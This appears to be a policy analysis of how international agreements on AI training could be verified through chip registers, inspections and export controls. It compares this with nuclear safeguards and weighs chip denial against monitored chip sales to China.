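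A large training run leaves traces on many chips, so inspectors need to examine only a few of them. Shavit calculates that for an owner with 100,000 H100s, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,300 inspections a year, because that run used only about a thirtieth as much computation.

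Shavit assumes the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 operations anywhere would then take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had 280 in 2021. But those 10 million chips equal only 30 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so the inspectorate would soon have to be larger.

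The plan also depends on technology that doesn't fully exist. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and nobody has proved that inspectors could reliably spot a forged transcript. Export controls would most help to support another of Shavit's assumptions, that governments can detect each new chip factory from its purchases of lithography machines. Dutch licence files can help show those purchases as long as Chinese factories depend on ASML's scanners.

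### A treaty built on supply controls

The most detailed recent proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek used about three times the upper limit to train its V3 model.

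Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to a declared site. It would also hand over a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

The treaty would also turn export controls into a joint system. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

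Sales of chipmaking tools would need unanimous approval from a council that would initially consist of the United States and China. The proposal sets stricter rules for tools than for chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory could supply a country long after it had left the treaty. As drafted, the rule would let China veto ASML's deliveries to an American factory and let the United States veto sales to SMIC. The council could also cap the number of AI chips that members make each year.

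*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors should track chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites, which are hard to find. The treaty's drafters think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think a site with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

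A small error in the chip count would therefore matter a great deal. If China left 1 per cent of Huawei's estimated 2026 output off the register, the missing chips would be equivalent to about 8,800 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they could perform 10^24 operations in a little over three days. Outside estimates of Huawei's output differ by much more than 1 per cent, so estimates based on imported tools and memory can't verify this treaty, and inspectors would have to be inside SMIC's factories.

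The paper acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. It suggests starting with measures that build confidence and make AI projects more transparent.

### How nuclear inspections compare

Nuclear trade rules combine export controls with inspections that the buyer accepts. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, members may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, coordinates the controls. A country that wants to import a reactor therefore has a reason to admit inspectors, who can compare its declarations with the seller's records.

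Chip controls provide sellers' records but have no equivalent of nuclear safeguards. They do have one initial advantage, because parts of the chip supply chain are more concentrated than the supply of nuclear dual-use goods. Sastry and colleagues note that between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one company.

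Chips are harder to count than nuclear reactors. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Nvidia sells millions of processors a year, and they don't emit radiation that border detectors could pick up. Chips also become obsolete quickly, so a register needs constant updating, but new chips with better security features could replace much of the untracked stock within several years.

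The bigger difference is that an inspector can infer less from finding an AI chip than from finding highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, so finding it in the wrong place is strong evidence of a weapons programme. The same AI chip can be used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions, and most of its uses are civilian. The finished model is also a file that someone can copy and run on far fewer chips than it took to train, whereas someone who stole a bomb design would still need the uranium.

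There is also no inspector that both sides accept. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China would each want to inspect a rival that was still developing AI. American–Soviet arms control is a closer model. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of a former missile factory for 13 years, and weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that came out. Checks like these can't show what a chip has computed.

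The two sides would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. China has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, so it is unlikely to accept data reported by an American chip as proof. Baker and colleagues suggest using separate devices that both governments have examined, though nobody has yet built and tested a full system.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China doesn't recognise its government. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

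### What better algorithms do to a chip count

Even a perfect chip inventory would become less informative over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same level of capability. Sixteen H100s, the most that their proposed treaty would leave unmonitored in one place, need about two years to train a model with 10^24 operations. After three more years of progress at the estimated rate, they could train an equally capable model in 27 days.

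Inspections would also require more inspectors. To catch models of the same capability after two years, they would have to look for training runs a ninth of the size. Shavit's figure of 232 inspectors would rise to about 2,100, even if the world's stock of chips didn't grow.

A treaty body could lower its limits to keep up with steady progress, but it would have little warning of a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research on more capable general AI, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's work as well as machines, and export-control records would help little.

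Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses DeepSeek to argue that efficient algorithms have already weakened a policy based on hardware. DeepSeek is not a clear example, because it had good chips as well as efficient methods. It trained V3 on H800s, Nvidia's modified H100s, and DePue's analysis suggests that it has since used Blackwell chips.

Sastry and colleagues argue that although matching an old model gets cheaper every year, the best models will still come from the few organisations with the most chips, as long as more computation produces better models. Counting chips is therefore more useful for verifying an agreement about the largest new models than for verifying a permanent ban on a particular capability.

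### Denial or monitored sales

One argument for strictly denying China chips is that it can't hide chips it doesn't have. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to join an agreement. They also say that the United States might not need an agreement in the short term if strong controls preserved its lead and it protected its models from theft, because it could then control the most advanced AI through its own laws.

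*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, gives reasons to doubt the main alternative, selling chips with conditions. It cites an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let China buy almost 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year. Tang and Tran argue that the sales help Chinese developers now without slowing Beijing's effort to replace American chips, and that US officials would struggle to audit compliance with the conditions inside China.

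But denying chips to China can make monitoring harder. Sastry and colleagues warn that it strengthens China's incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement, which would leave other governments less able to govern AI through chips. Shavit suggests that if both countries agreed on permitted uses and could verify them, the United States might be able to lift some restrictions. Baker and colleagues similarly favor checking how buyers use chips over banning sales to whole countries, partly because American companies would earn more.

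Both arguments assume verification methods that aren't ready. Selling China monitored chips also may not reduce the number of unmonitored ones. Suppose China makes the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in a year, all hidden from foreign inspectors, and then buys 880,000 H200s under perfect monitoring. Inspectors can now see half of the new computing power instead of none, but the hidden amount hasn't changed. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

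Monitored sales would make an agreement easier to verify only if China made fewer chips of its own as a result or opened its factories to inspection in return. So far neither has happened. According to Tang and Tran, Beijing has reportedly approved some imports on condition that the buyer also takes a minimum share of domestic chips. They add that monitoring conditions can push China towards its own chips by raising fears of foreign spying.

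Restricting lithography tools makes more sense for verification than restricting chips. Tool controls limit chip production that outsiders can't see, while chip sales at least let inspectors ask for something in return. Scher and colleagues' draft makes the same distinction.

Chatham House favours several layers of control instead of relying on export controls. Governments would limit how much computation developers can use for training, control who can run powerful models and at what scale, and verify cloud companies' customers. Evading all three would be harder than evading one. But the checks on cloud customers wouldn't affect a Chinese developer with its own chips and model, so they would work better against companies that rent computing power abroad than against a government determined to cheat.

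Checks on cloud customers can also spread to people who pose no risk. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran pointed out that if a developer could split a job among ten sites, regulators might have to cut the reporting limit to a tenth. University researchers and start-ups could then come under closer monitoring.

### Controls as bargaining chips

Chatham House also criticises Washington for changing its policy so often that allies can't plan around it, and for treating advanced chips as something to bargain with. If the US government can suspend the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce, China has reason to suspect that Washington would also overlook a treaty violation in return for concessions, or allege one to gain leverage. Allies that supply the licensing records would have the same doubts.

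Every arms control treaty is a bargain, so bargaining over export controls isn't a weakness in itself. Whether it becomes one depends on what the United States gets in return. Allowing more chip sales in exchange for inspectors at SMIC would let the United States learn something it can't find out now. If it traded those sales for minerals or tariff revenue instead, it would have less to offer when it wanted the inspectors.
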